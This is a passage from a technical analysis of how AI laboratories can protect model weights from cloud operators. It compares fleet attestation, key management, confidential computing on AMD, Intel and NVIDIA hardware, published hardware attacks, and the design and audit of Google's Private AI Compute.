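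Operators have legitimate uses for this ability. Cloud companies move running virtual machines between servers for maintenance, and the host software has to copy a virtual machine's memory to move it. Many virtual machines with accelerators can't be moved this way, but their host still controls the main processor's memory and often the accelerator's driver. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that can deny the host access, whatever software the host runs, and list this among the features needed to protect weights from the most capable states.

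Even with Amazon's Nitro System, the best objection to this claim, Amazon writes the software that keeps its staff out of a workload's memory and can replace that software.

Google's documentation supports the third step. It describes confidential computing as a way to isolate sensitive workloads from Google's administrative access, even if the hypervisor is malicious. Google would not need a separate technology for this isolation if passing a boot check already provided it.

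### Who holds the keys to encrypted disks and cables

Operators already encrypt their disks and much of their network traffic, which protects against someone who steals a drive or taps a cable. But Google, for example, writes the conditions for releasing its storage keys and runs the service that enforces them. Google Cloud also runs its authorisation and key provisioning services in trusted execution environments, so that someone with full control of the underlying machine, such as an administrator, can't take the keys, but a customer would still depend on Google for the code that runs inside.

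Some customers manage their own keys through the cloud company's key service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that decrypting the weights then requires permission in the service's policy rather than knowledge of the key, so anyone who can edit the policy can give themselves permission. In their example, an intruder takes over the administrator account of a model owner that uses Amazon's cloud. The intruder finds the encrypted weights in storage, identifies the key that encrypted them, edits the policy and decrypts the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also conclude that the cloud company could bypass the policy, because it has physical and network access to the key service.

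A model owner can avoid this by running the key service on its own machine, outside the cloud. The owner then has to protect the keys itself and, if it wants to release them only to approved environments, check attestation evidence correctly. If the training server is an ordinary one, this setup protects only the stored copy, because the owner sends the key to the server when the job starts, and the host can read both the key and the decrypted weights from memory. An operator that had saved the encrypted checkpoint earlier could then decrypt it.

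Network encryption has the same weakness, because the host software handles the data before encryption and after decryption.

### Reputation and contracts

A large cloud company caught copying a customer's model could lose many other customers and face lawsuits, particularly if, like AWS, it had promised in its service terms to restrict operator access. deeglaze, in the personal blog *Move fast, make shit*, criticises people who take confidential computing to mean that a cloud host will attack its customers as soon as it finds a security hole, and argues that customers have to trust their host. Most companies trust a host with their email and accounts, so one might expect the same trust to be enough for model weights.

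Weights are harder to protect from the operator, partly because copying them leaves the original intact, so the owner may never notice. The large cloud companies also develop AI models and may compete with the laboratories that rent from them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that outsiders can struggle to verify limits on operator access.

Deterring an operator from copying weights depends on the chance of being caught. If being caught would cost the operator 20 billion dollars, a one-in-a-hundred chance makes the expected cost of copying 200 million dollars, and a one-in-two chance makes it 10 billion. Evidence that customers could check themselves would increase that chance, but a fleet check doesn't provide any.

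A contract also can't stop a court or government from ordering the operator to hand over data. If the operator can decrypt the weights, it can comply.

### Who is measured and who is convinced

A fleet check measures the operator's server and gives the evidence to the operator's own systems. Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trust, a choice one party makes about a system, from trustworthiness, a quality of that system. A fleet check gives the operator good grounds for choosing to trust a server, but the model owner has to make its own choice without seeing the evidence.

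| Check | What is measured | Who judges the evidence | Who is convinced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's fleet checks | The server's boot software and devices | Titan and Google's verifier | Google's other servers and its job scheduler |
| Azure's host attestation | The host's boot record | Microsoft's Host Attestation Service | The rest of Azure |
| Customer's confidential virtual machine, with Google's verifier | The virtual machine and the hardware isolating it | Google | The customer, if it trusts Google's verdict |
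| The same virtual machine, with an outside verifier | The virtual machine and the hardware isolating it | Another company, or the customer itself | The customer |

The third row shows why it matters who runs the verifier, even when a customer receives attestation results. In describing Google Cloud Attestation, its verification service for confidential environments, Google Cloud names itself as an example of the party that configures the policy for judging evidence. It also writes that the service evaluates evidence against endorsed values and Google's internal security policies, so a customer who accepts the result is relying on policies that Google writes for itself.

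*Verifier Governance* (2025), from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, calls the verifier the "ultimate arbiter" of a workload's identity and security state. It warns that even confidential computing may not fully protect a customer's data from a cloud company that runs the verifier and acts maliciously. It suggests isolating the verifier from the cloud company, decentralising it, or closely and continuously auditing the one the company runs.

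Google Cloud customers can use Intel's verifier (Intel Trust Authority) or build their own instead of using Google's. NCC Group (2025) tested how Google's Confidential Space product, which runs workloads in a confidential virtual machine, interacts with both Google's verifier and Intel's. Customers who choose Intel's no longer have to rely on Google's verdict, but they rely more heavily on Intel, which also made the processor in that test.

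Birkholz and colleagues describe a further safeguard, in which the verifier must first prove its own state to the party that will rely on it. The customer could require evidence that the verifier is running the expected code before accepting its judgements. The customer would have to check that evidence directly, so it would need at least a small verifier of its own.

An outside verifier can't make up for a lack of hardware isolation. If Microsoft gave customers every host's boot log, they could confirm that a host had started a particular kernel with debugging off. But that kernel could still read their memory, and administrators could still use approved tools after boot. To protect the weights from the operator, the evidence has to show that the hardware stops the host from reading the customer's memory, and the model owner or someone it trusts has to judge that evidence before releasing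 the key.

### A laboratory that rents its servers

An AI laboratory that rents from a cloud company can put itself in that position, because it is a separate organisation with its own staff and machines. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* starts from the same situation. A model's owner can't be sure that a host administrator won't extract the model. The infrastructure provider also can't be sure that the customer's workload is harmless, so it has its own reasons to want control over the host.

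NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* proposes a division of responsibilities for running a model in a confidential virtual machine:

- The model provider approves the software and decides when its keys may be released.
- The platform operator launches the virtual machine and keeps it available, but has no access to the unencrypted weights, the keys or the running machine's memory.
- A key-release authority holds the reference values and checks the evidence.

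The model provider and the operator don't need full access to each other's source code. They agree on signed software, permitted network connections, logging rules and the policy for releasing keys, though NVIDIA expects sensitive deployments to add source review or an outside audit. This arrangement protects the weights from the operator only if the operator doesn't also control the release of keys.

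This table compares fleet checks, fleet checks with staff controls, and this kind of arrangement. It assumes that each works as its designers describe and that the laboratory and the cloud company are separate.

| Adversary | Fleet checks alone | Fleet checks plus staff controls | Hardware isolation, with keys held by the model owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote intruder who breaks into a running host | Weak: the intruder can read memory, but will struggle to survive a reboot | Better: stolen staff credentials give less access, but a kernel flaw still works | Strong, unless the flaw is in the laboratory's own software |
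| Firmware implant | Strong, unless an approved version contains it or an interposer hides it | Strong, and harder for one person to get malicious firmware approved | Strong if the implant is in the host's firmware, weaker if it is in the chips that provide the isolation |
| Technician with physical access | Partial: catches altered firmware and many swapped parts | Partial: encryption also protects stolen drives and tapped cables | Partial: a stolen memory module is unreadable, but an attack on the chips may work |
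| Rogue administrator | Weak: approved tools may read memory | Strong where staff have no login or need a second person | Strong, unless the administrator also controls key release |
| Colluding management | None | Weak: the people who approve changes work for management | Strong against software, but management can attack the hardware |
| Legal compulsion of the operator | None: the operator can read the weights | None: the operator can still read them | The operator has no key to hand over |

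Fleet checks work best against firmware implants, the threat the companies largely designed them to stop. Staff controls add the most protection against a rogue administrator. Only the measures in the last column offer much protection against the operator itself, and they have exceptions that the laboratory would need to consider.

The operator still has physical possession of every server. NVIDIA excludes physical attacks and side channels (indirect leaks of information, for example through timing or power use) from what its design protects against. The operator also decides which machine runs which job. deeglaze describes how an operator could exploit this by extracting the secret keys from one machine's chip and then sending the target's workload to that machine, so the attacker needs to break only one machine in the fleet. deeglaze adds that Google did find a way to steal a chip's secrets.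 A model owner could restrict its keys to a list of particular chips, but the operator would know which ones to attack. Such an attack takes skill and money, so hardware isolation makes copying weights much harder and more expensive, but not impossible.

NVIDIA also lists three threats its design doesn't stop: a malicious virtual machine image supplied by the model provider, vulnerable code inside the virtual machine, and a compromised key-release administrator. A laboratory's own engineers usually control all three. The laboratory could block all access by its cloud company and still lose its weights to an employee who adds a few lines to the approved training program.

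If only the laboratory has the keys, a legal order to the cloud company can obtain the encrypted weights but not readable ones, unless the company is also made to attack its own hardware. An order to the laboratory would obtain the keys, but the laboratory would know about it. It might not know about an order sent to its cloud company.

These protections also have to cover every machine that handles the weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks confidential computing fourth in importance and calls for equivalent protection during fine-tuning, when developers train an existing model further. If a laboratory serves its model from protected servers but fine-tunes it on ordinary ones, the operator can copy the weights then.

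### A cloud company that trains its own model

Google trains models on its own servers, so it is both the operator and the model owner, as is a laboratory that builds its own data centre. "Keys held by the model owner" then means keys held by the operator, so the last column of the table no longer helps against colluding management or legal compulsion. Management can order the release of the key, and a government can compel management to release it.

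Hardware isolation still helps such a company against its own staff and intruders. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, acknowledges that attackers or insiders can bypass some traditional security measures, and proposes keeping weights encrypted while they are in use. According to the paper, trusted execution environments could in principle cover a model from its initial training onwards, though running a finished model in one is easier than training it there.

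For models with dangerous capabilities, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the owner may want to keep the weights from itself, starting with the first training run. They say the owner can either train on well-protected ordinary servers and destroy the unencrypted copies afterwards, or do all the training inside trusted execution environments. With the first method, an outsider can't confirm that the owner destroyed every copy. The second avoids making readable copies outside the protected hardware, but the owner still chooses the code that runs inside.

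To exclude the operator, the company must therefore give up the ability to act alone, either by splitting authority among people who can't easily collude or by giving some of it to an outsider. Thiergart and colleagues recommend enforcing approval by two people with split knowledge, meaning that each has part of a key and neither part is useful alone. As a toy example, suppose the key is 73. The company picks a random first share, 28, and makes the second share 45, so that the last two digits of their sum are 73. Someone who has only 45 learns nothing about the key, because every key from 00 to 99 is still possible, each with exactly one matching first share.

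Splitting the decryption key between two employees stops a dishonest one from decrypting the weights alone, but management can instruct both. If an outside body holds one of the shares, management needs that body's agreement. The key also has to be generated and reassembled inside a trusted execution environment, after each holder has checked that the environment is running approved code. On an ordinary server, the company could read the whole key and would no longer need the outside body.

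The choice of outsider affects which adversaries the arrangement stops. An auditor paid by the company may be reluctant to refuse the company's requests. A government agency could resist the company's management but would do little against compulsion by its own government. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private companies can vet their staff well enough against the most capable states, or whether governments will also have to help with the vetting.

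An outside verifier also has to understand what it is approving. A large training cluster needs frequent updates to its kernels, drivers and training code, and each update changes the reference values. If the outsider accepts whatever values the company sends, the company is still choosing them, even though the outsider signs them. To check them properly, the outsider has to review each change, or at least the changes to code that can reach the weights, quickly enough to avoid stalling training or leaving servers running with known flaws.

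Tamper-evident logs can help where reviewing every update in advance is impractical. The Confidential Computing Consortium requires verifiers to log who approved each policy change and which policy applied to each decision. An outsider with a copy of the log could later discover that the company had approved a suspicious kernel. By then, the company might already have copied the weights, so the log is mainly a deterrent, and it works only if the company can't run servers that the outside verifier never checks.

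## What confidential computing adds

Confidential computing offers a model owner the hardware isolation and independent evidence that fleet checks lack, though both have limits. On an AI server, the owner's software usually runs in a confidential virtual machine on the main processor, using AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX. A confidential mode on the server's NVIDIA GPUs extends the protection to them.

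### From power-on to loaded weights

Suppose a laboratory rents a server with eight GPUs. In advance, it encrypts its weights so that it can store them with the operator. It also builds a guest image, which contains the operating system and programs that will run inside the virtual machine, and records the measurements the image should produce. The laboratory's key service will release the key that decrypts the weights only to a machine that reports those measurements.

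After the operator switches the server on and it goes through its ordinary fleet check, its hypervisor launches the confidential virtual machine. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains what happens next on an AMD server. The AMD Secure Processor, a small processor inside the main chip, generates an encryption key for this virtual machine from a random number generator on the chip. It passes the key to the chip's memory controller over a connection that the hypervisor can't use. The controller then encrypts what the virtual machine writes to memory and decrypts what it reads back. When the virtual machine pauses and the hypervisor takes over, the hardware also encrypts the virtual machine's registers. An operator could still approve a host kernel that copies the virtual machine's memory, and the server would still pass the fleet check, but the copies would contain only ciphertext.

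Encryption alone would not stop the host from interfering with the guest's memory. The hypervisor decides which physical memory each guest address maps to, so it could give the guest the wrong block or old data. AMD's chips therefore keep a table of which virtual machine owns each block and check it when software accesses memory.

Before the guest starts, the Secure Processor measures its initial image. Intel's chips do the same and add four registers, much like a TPM's, that the guest can extend as it boots. This is measured boot applied to the laboratory's software instead of the operator's. If the operator added a copying tool to the image, the measurement would change and the key service would withhold the key.

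Each GPU loads its own firmware and enters confidential mode, in which it blocks outside access to its protected memory. The GPU and the guest agree on session keys using SPDM, the standard for authenticating devices. NVIDIA publishes little about parts of this start-up sequence, so for *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed much of it from the driver's code. The order in which some of the GPU's internal processors start remained unclear to them.

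The GPU can't read the guest's encrypted memory directly. Instead, the guest encrypts the data with a session key and places it in a buffer in ordinary memory, and the GPU reads it from there (Asad and Grunseid, 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*). The guest's commands to the GPU are also encrypted, as is the traffic between GPUs over NVLink, the fast connection that joins the GPUs in a server.

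### Combining the evidence and releasing the key

The processor and the GPUs each sign their own evidence, and a laboratory needs both. The processor's evidence doesn't cover the GPU's firmware. The GPU's evidence does, but it doesn't cover the guest driver that loads the firmware, and a malicious driver could interfere with the session keys. The laboratory therefore has to make sure that the processor's evidence covers the part of the guest's disk that holds the driver, and that both sets of evidence come from the same machine.

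CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) describes one way to do this. CENSUS, a security company, tested a Google Cloud server with Intel TDX and NVIDIA's H100 GPUs. Intel's service for checking both kinds of evidence together did not work on Google Cloud at the time, so CENSUS linked them by hand:

1. The client sends the guest a nonce.
2. The guest creates a key pair and a certificate. It obtains signed evidence from the processor that includes the nonce and a hash of the certificate.
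3. The client checks that the signature leads back to Intel, and that the measurements, nonce and hash are the expected ones.
4. The client opens an encrypted connection to the guest using that certificate.
5. The guest collects the GPU's evidence and sends the result over this connection. The client checks it against a policy.
6. The client sends its workload over the same connection.

In a key-release system, the weight key would travel in step 6. The connection ends inside the guest, so the host relays the key but cannot read it. The guest then fetches the encrypted weights from the operator's storage, decrypts them in its protected memory and sends them to the GPUs.

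Many such systems have a weak link between the attestation evidence and the connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden examined seven ways of tying the two together. None prevented an attacker from getting a client to check a legitimate server and then encrypt its data to a malicious one. A key service with this flaw could check a sound machine and send the weight key to a compromised one.

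### What the operator still controls

The operator runs everything around the guest. If the hardware works as designed, its powers on this server are as follows:

| Task | What the operator can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | Choose the machine, delay the launch or refuse it | Start a different guest image and still get the key |
| Memory | Decide which physical memory the guest gets | Read the contents, or swap them without detection |
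| Storage and network | Delay, block or delete the encrypted weights | Decrypt them |
| Availability | Pause the guest or cut the power | Read the guest's registers while it is paused |
| Maintenance | Repair the server and decide when to update its firmware | Get the key with firmware that the laboratory's policy rejects |

NVIDIA expects the platform operator to remain trusted for availability, since the operator can always switch the machine off. Doing so could set the laboratory's work back by days.

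The table assumes that the laboratory administers the guest, but cloud companies often run Kubernetes on a customer's behalf. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) points out that a Kubernetes administrator can use an ordinary command to enter the confidential virtual machine with full privileges. Memory encryption doesn't help, because the administrator is then inside the virtual machine it protects. In the paper's system, a kernel module in the guest measures the AI program itself, and a separate service gives the decryption keys only to that program. The system also turns off the guest kernel's functions for copying memory.

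### Who signs and who checks

In confidential computing, the chip makers vouch for the evidence, not the operator. AMD's signatures trace back to secrets it fuses into each chip during manufacture, and Intel certifies the key that signs evidence on its servers. NVIDIA certifies its GPUs, publishes the reference values for their firmware and offers a service that checks their evidence.

The laboratory therefore has to trust these companies to build chips without backdoors, protect their root keys and write sound firmware. Asad and colleagues describe this as replacing trust in many parties with concentrated trust in one, though a server with GPUs requires trust in at least two. A chip maker is a better party to trust than the operator in one respect. It normally has neither the server nor the encrypted weights, so it would have to work with the operator or attack it to obtain the model. This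 advantage disappears if the operator designs its own chips.

Customers have limited ways to check the chip maker. CENSUS rebuilt Intel's evidence-signing program from its source code and got an exact match. It found no way to do the same for the TDX module, the Intel software that isolates the virtual machines, so it had to trust that measurement. CENSUS also notes that Intel can re-sign attestation keys, so it advises customers to check the measurements themselves instead of relying on a service's verdict.

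The laboratory can choose who checks the evidence:

| Verifier | How it works | Whom the laboratory trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Attestation | Google compares the evidence with its own reference values and policies, then issues a signed token | The chip makers, and Google as both operator and verifier |
| Intel Trust Authority | Intel checks the evidence and issues a signed token, which the laboratory compares with its own policy | The chip makers, with Intel as both signer and verifier on an Intel server |
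| The laboratory's own verifier | The laboratory fetches certificates and revocation lists from the chip makers and compares the measurements itself | The chip makers, and its own software |

Google's option is the most convenient for its customers, because other Google services, such as its store for passwords and keys, accept the tokens directly. But if a laboratory kept its weight key in that store, the operator would both judge the evidence and hold the key. According to Google Cloud, a laboratory that prefers its own verifier can use open-source tools to get the evidence directly from the confidential virtual machine.

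### What it costs on one server

Asad and Grunseid measured the slowdown on a server with two Intel Xeon processors and eight NVIDIA Blackwell B200 GPUs. They ran each workload with the protection on and off, using the same machine and disks. The table gives their main results.

| Workload | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Running a 229-billion-parameter model on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
| Running the same model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
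| The same, with short answers of 256 tokens | About 14% |
| Running an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU with unmodified software | 34 to 39% |
| Training a 41-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs | 13% |
| Training a 43-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on eight GPUs | 11% |

(Tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token.)

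GPUs calculate almost as fast in confidential mode, so nearly all the slowdown comes from encrypted communication. Sending one command to a GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer. One common program for running models sends about 185 commands for each step of text generation, which should add about 2.2 milliseconds per step. Asad and Grunseid measured an increase of 2.28 milliseconds, from 4.51 to 6.79. Engineers can avoid most of this by bundling the commands. On a single GPU, the largest slowdowns came from software that waited for each new token to travel back to the processor, and a patch brought the slowdown below 1 per cent.

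Encrypting traffic between GPUs reduced their bandwidth by 10 to 18 per cent, and software can't remove this slowdown. It affects training more than ordinary use of a model because the GPUs exchange results throughout each training step. At the measured rates, a job that would take 90 days on an unprotected server would take about 100 to 102 days. Asad and Grunseid's summary gives a slowdown of 10 to 13 per cent for training, but this leaves out one run in a lower-precision number format, which took 24 per cent longer. That format was slower on this server even without protection.

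Loading weights is much slower in confidential mode. In different tests, data moved between the processor and a GPU at 3.5 to 10 gigabytes per second, compared with about 52 without protection. Loading 100 gigabytes onto one GPU would take 10 to 29 seconds instead of 2, but the delay occurs only when the job starts or resumes.

Schambach and colleagues found a much larger throughput overhead of 35 to 63 per cent when they ran an 8-billion-parameter model on one H200, an older GPU. This is closer to Asad and Grunseid's result for unmodified software. Schambach and colleagues used a different serving program and short answers of 128 tokens, and both may have raised the figure.

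Two employees of Confidential.ai, which presumably has an interest in low overhead figures, wrote the Blackwell benchmark. They describe their settings in detail, and NVIDIA, which has a similar interest, also reports a small overhead for running models. The benchmark doesn't measure how long attestation or starting the virtual machine takes, or test whether the protection holds. Its results cover only one server, and a large training run would add the overhead of encrypting traffic between servers. Engineers also lose detailed GPU profiling, which NVIDIA disables in confidential mode to avoid leaking protected data.

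### Flaws that the host's software can exploit

The guest shares the processor's caches and other internal parts with the host, which also controls when the guest runs. The host may therefore be able to exploit side channels, only some of which chip makers have closed. One research tool, TDXRay, traces which parts of memory a TDX virtual machine uses. AMD reviewed the research for any effect on its own chips. In its response, also titled *TDXRay*, AMD called the techniques already known and outside its threat model, and advised developers to write code whose timing doesn't depend on secrets.

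Leaking 2 terabytes of weights this way would be slow, but an operator that stores the encrypted checkpoint would need to leak only the decryption key, which may be just 32 bytes long.

Firmware flaws are more serious because they can disable the protection completely. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed one called Fabricked. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, a malicious cloud host could use software alone to read and change the memory of an SEV-SNP virtual machine and forge its attestation. The attack worked every time. In September, XCA's *Mior* (2026) described another software-only attack on SEV-SNP with similar results.

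AMD's threat model includes a malicious host, so the company gave Fabricked an official vulnerability number and issued firmware updates, which the operator has to install. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* describes a similar process for its own chips, in which the parties involved must deploy updated components before customers can use attestation to confirm them. A laboratory can require a minimum firmware version in its key-release policy, so an operator that delays an update would lose access to the key, but this doesn't help before a fix exists. The researchers told AMD about Fabricked in August 2025, eight months before it became public, and anyone else who had found the flaw could have forged the evidence that customers check.

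Some flaws leave damage that an update can't repair. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) demonstrates a software attack that extracts the root attestation secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, an older generation. The secret is fused into the chip, and the signing keys, including those for newer firmware versions, derive from it. Someone who has it could make a compromised machine appear up to date. A cautious laboratory would probably refuse to release keys to processors of that generation.

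### Physical access to the server

Asad and colleagues note that SEV-SNP's threat model assumes that the company running the hypervisor is an adversary, but that the company housing the machine will not attack the hardware while it is running. In a public cloud these are normally the same company.

Several groups have shown that this trust matters in practice. Two attacks announced in 2025, WireTap and Battering RAM, used devices attached to a server's memory to defeat SGX, Intel's older technology for protecting individual programs. Both worked on servers with an older type of memory, while TEE.fail, which followed in October 2025, worked on current servers. The Hacker News (2025) reports that TEE.fail extracted cryptographic keys from Intel TDX and from AMD's latest version of SEV-SNP, in some cases including attestation keys from fully updated machines.

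TEE.fail also affects GPUs indirectly because, according to SecurityWeek, NVIDIA's confidential mode relies on the confidential virtual machine as its trust anchor. An attacker with a stolen attestation key could run an AI workload without any protection while the attestation evidence still looked correct. The attacker's own computer could then look like a protected server in a data centre to a key service that accepts any genuine chip.

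The most recent attack is DDRop, which De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) disclosed in September in *DDRop*. They trace it to the memory encryption on Intel's and AMD's server chips, which keeps data confidential but doesn't guarantee freshness, so the processor can't detect whether it is reading the latest data or an old copy. On Intel TDX, they took control of protected virtual machines and forged attestation reports. The effect on AMD was more limited. The device costs less than 200 dollars, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, and the attacker needs control of the server's software and brief physical access. An outsider would find it hard to get both, but an operator already has them, so its remaining obstacles are the skill required and the risk that an employee reveals the attack.

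Intel and AMD both responded that these attacks are out of scope. Intel said that WireTap and Battering RAM fall outside the protection its memory encryption offers, and that it would not issue a vulnerability number. It recommended an integrity mode on newer processors as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) kept this position and lists Xeon 6, the processor family used in the Blackwell benchmark, as affected. AMD wrote in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Both companies gave the same reason after DDRop.

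Intel did update its revocation lists to limit the damage from one result of TEE.fail, a bot the researchers built that produced fake attestations with a genuine Intel key. According to a post on Intel Community, the company's forum, a verifier using an old copy of the list will continue to accept the fakes. A laboratory that runs its own verifier therefore has to keep these lists current.

A proper fix would require new hardware. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, considers it unrealistic to wait for that, partly because Intel discontinued an earlier design that resisted this kind of attack, in part for performance reasons. Accelerators have similar gaps. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Accelerator TEE Designs*, reviewed 51 research and industry designs and found that many lack memory encryption and can't defend against physical threats.

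Intel and others propose ways to prove who physically controls a machine. In Intel's scheme, the owner of a server signs a statement that includes the processor's unique identifier. AMD can issue signing keys tied to a particular cloud company. Sakurai's version works with several makers' chips and adds about 5 milliseconds to a check. With any of these, a laboratory could refuse to send its key to a machine outside a known company's data centres, which would block an attacker who passes off a compromised server at home as part of a cloud.

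These schemes don't protect the laboratory from the cloud company. Sakurai's threat model excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's machines and leaves physical security to the organisation. A laboratory that accepts such a certificate trusts the operator not to open its own servers.

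## Two inference services that build on fleet checks

Google and Apple each run an AI service that they promise will keep users' data from the company operating the servers. Google's Private AI Compute, launched in November 2025, runs on Google's machines. Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) began in 2024 on Apple's machines, and in June 2026 Apple extended it to servers in Google Cloud. On Google's servers, both services start from Titan and measured boot, but both companies had to add much more before they could ask users to trust the service to protect their data from its operator.

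Both services protect the data users send and receive during inference (running a finished model). Neither trains models or is designed to protect weights. Google owns the weights that Private AI Compute loads and does not promise to keep them from itself. Apple built its models with technology from Google's Gemini family, and its commitments also concern user data. Still, someone who sends private messages to a cloud server has much the same problem as a model owner who sends weights to one.

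### How Private AI Compute handles a request

Some features on Google's phones work with very private material, such as the sound around the user, the contents of the screen or end-to-end encrypted messages. Google used to process such data on the phone. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) explains that newer features need models too large for a phone, so the data has to go to a server. A request takes this route:

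1. The phone encrypts the request and sends it through a relay run by another company, Cloudflare or Fastly. The relay hides the phone's internet address from Google.
2. A frontend server at Google decrypts the request.
3. An orchestration server chooses a machine to run the model.
4. The model runs on Google's own accelerators, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs).
5. Another server checks the response against Google's policies, for example for copyrighted text.
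6. The response returns to the phone.

The servers in steps 2, 3 and 5 run in confidential virtual machines on AMD processors. For step 4, Google built what it calls a hardened TPU platform, using a hardware feature named the Titanium Intelligence Enclave. Google began extending its Titanium security architecture to TPUs with the sixth generation of the chip. It describes the result as "comparable to a typical TEE" but gives few details for outsiders to check this.

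Google bans shell access to these machines, even in an emergency. By default, no user data may leave through logs, monitoring tools or crash dumps.

### The key that a phone trusts

A phone can't inspect Google's servers, so it relies on a key. The phone's software includes a public key, and the private half is in Keystore, Google's internal key service. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, a review by NCC Group, describe how a frontend server gets to use it:

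1. The server starts in its confidential virtual machine and sends attestation evidence to Borg Prime, the central controller of Google's job scheduler.
2. Borg Prime checks that the evidence comes from genuine hardware running the expected software. If it does, Borg Prime returns a signed token that soon expires.
3. The server shows the token to Keystore.
4. Keystore does the decryption that the phone's connection requires.

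The servers further along the route identify themselves to one another with similar tokens. Titan attests each machine from its first changeable code up to the operating system, and Google checks the evidence against its internal reference values.

The phone, like a server in Google's fleet, therefore verifies only that the other side can use its key.

Anderson and colleagues describe how Google could use this control. Borg Prime could issue a fraudulent token to a modified frontend server that sends a copy of each request elsewhere. Keystore would accept the token, and the phone would not detect the modified server. They conclude that Google has limited the risk of exposure well, "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so".

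They consider this unavoidable because someone has to build the chip that processes the data, and the builder could always add a hidden channel to it. In theory, a service could compute on encrypted data or split each computation among independent companies. But these techniques can handle only simple tasks, such as producing a digital signature, and AI inference takes millions to billions of times more computation.

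This argument holds for the chip, because hiding a channel in a TPU would take a new chip design and the cooperation of many engineers. But Google could issue the fraudulent token without involving the chip, by changing software it already runs. If phones relied on a verifier outside Google, the token would no longer be enough, and Google would have to attack the hardware.

### Hiding which user sent a request

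Google also tries to stop an attacker inside one server from picking out a particular person's requests. The relay hides the phone's address, but Google still has to confirm that each request comes from a genuine device and limit how many each device sends. It does this with blind signatures, which let a server sign a token without seeing it.

To see how this works with small numbers, suppose that Google publishes 55 and 3 and keeps 27 secret, and that every result is replaced by its remainder after division by 55.

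1. The phone picks a token, 9, and a random blinding number, 2. It cubes the blinding number to get 8, multiplies 8 by 9 to get 72, and keeps the remainder, 17.
2. The phone sends 17 to the signing server along with proof that it is a genuine device. The server raises 17 to the power 27 and returns the remainder, 8.
3. The phone divides 8 by its blinding number and gets 4, which is a valid signature on 9.
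4. Later the phone presents 9 and 4 through the relay. Anyone can check them, because 4 cubed is 64, which leaves 9.

The signing server saw 17 and 8 but never 9 or 4. Without the blinding number, it can't link the token to the phone it came from. Real tokens use numbers hundreds of digits long.

This protection can fail when only one phone asks for a token and a single request arrives moments later, because Google can then link the two. Anderson and colleagues rated this a medium risk. They also note that Google could identify users by cooperating with Cloudflare or Fastly, most plausibly under a court order.

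This kind of anonymity does not protect model weights. If 1,000 groups of servers run the same model, an attacker who wants one person's request must control the group that happens to receive it, while an attacker who wants the weights can target any group.

### What NCC Group reviewed

Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the review between April and September 2025. Of these, they spent 21 on the architecture, 20 on the cryptography of the connections, 44 on selected components and 15 on the public report.

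The review excluded the AMD SEV-SNP platform, which isolates the servers in steps 2, 3 and 5. It also excluded the phone apps and the code of ALTS, the protocol that encrypts traffic between Google's servers. The consultants considered the hardened TPU platform as part of the architecture but did not review its hardware in detail. The review therefore gives little assurance about the hardware isolation, which the Fabricked attack later defeated.

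Anderson and colleagues list 11 findings and rate three medium, four low and four informational. Two of the medium findings would let an attacker exhaust a server's memory, which threatens the service but not users' privacy. The third is the timing attack. Google replied that it was fixing the memory problems, and that its large number of users already makes the timing attack difficult.

The consultants depended on Google for much of what they saw. They lacked the internal permissions to check for themselves that crashes don't save user data, so Google crashed three programs while sharing its screen, and no memory dump appeared. Google said that only these three programs handle raw user data, which the consultants could not feasibly confirm. They also looked briefly at the more than 370 internal services that the system is allowed to contact. These limits on outgoing connections guard against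 accidents, but a malicious program could ignore them.

### What outsiders could check in 2025, and what Google has added

When the service launched, Google published a digest of each application binary in a public ledger before that binary handled any traffic. An outsider can use the ledger to see that Google has changed a program or to confirm that two people have the same copy, but a digest doesn't reveal what the program does.

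Auditors who wanted to go further needed access to Google's internal systems. Anderson and colleagues write that, in effect, only Google and the auditors it admits could tell whether someone had compromised a component. Google's instructions for auditors also didn't explain how to validate the keys that endorse each program, so auditors who followed them would have accepted an attacker's key. The consultants weren't sure whether the log covered every configuration file that affects security.

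Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced a memory that will let an assistant retain information between sessions. Until then, Private AI Compute had erased everything at the end of each task. At the same time, according to Help Net Security's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026), Google published a new technical brief, a tamper-proof public record of its server software, and the results of an independent audit. Phones will be able to check that the software is authentic before they send personal data.

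How much this reduces Google's control depends on whose signature the phones check. A fraudulent token from Borg Prime would no longer deceive them if they check evidence signed by the processor, but it still might if they check a statement from one of Google's own services.

The memory design keeps the decryption keys only on the user's devices, and an enclave in the cloud decrypts the stored data only while it handles a request. A model owner could control the release of its own keys in a similar way, but the weights would have to stay decrypted as long as the model was running.

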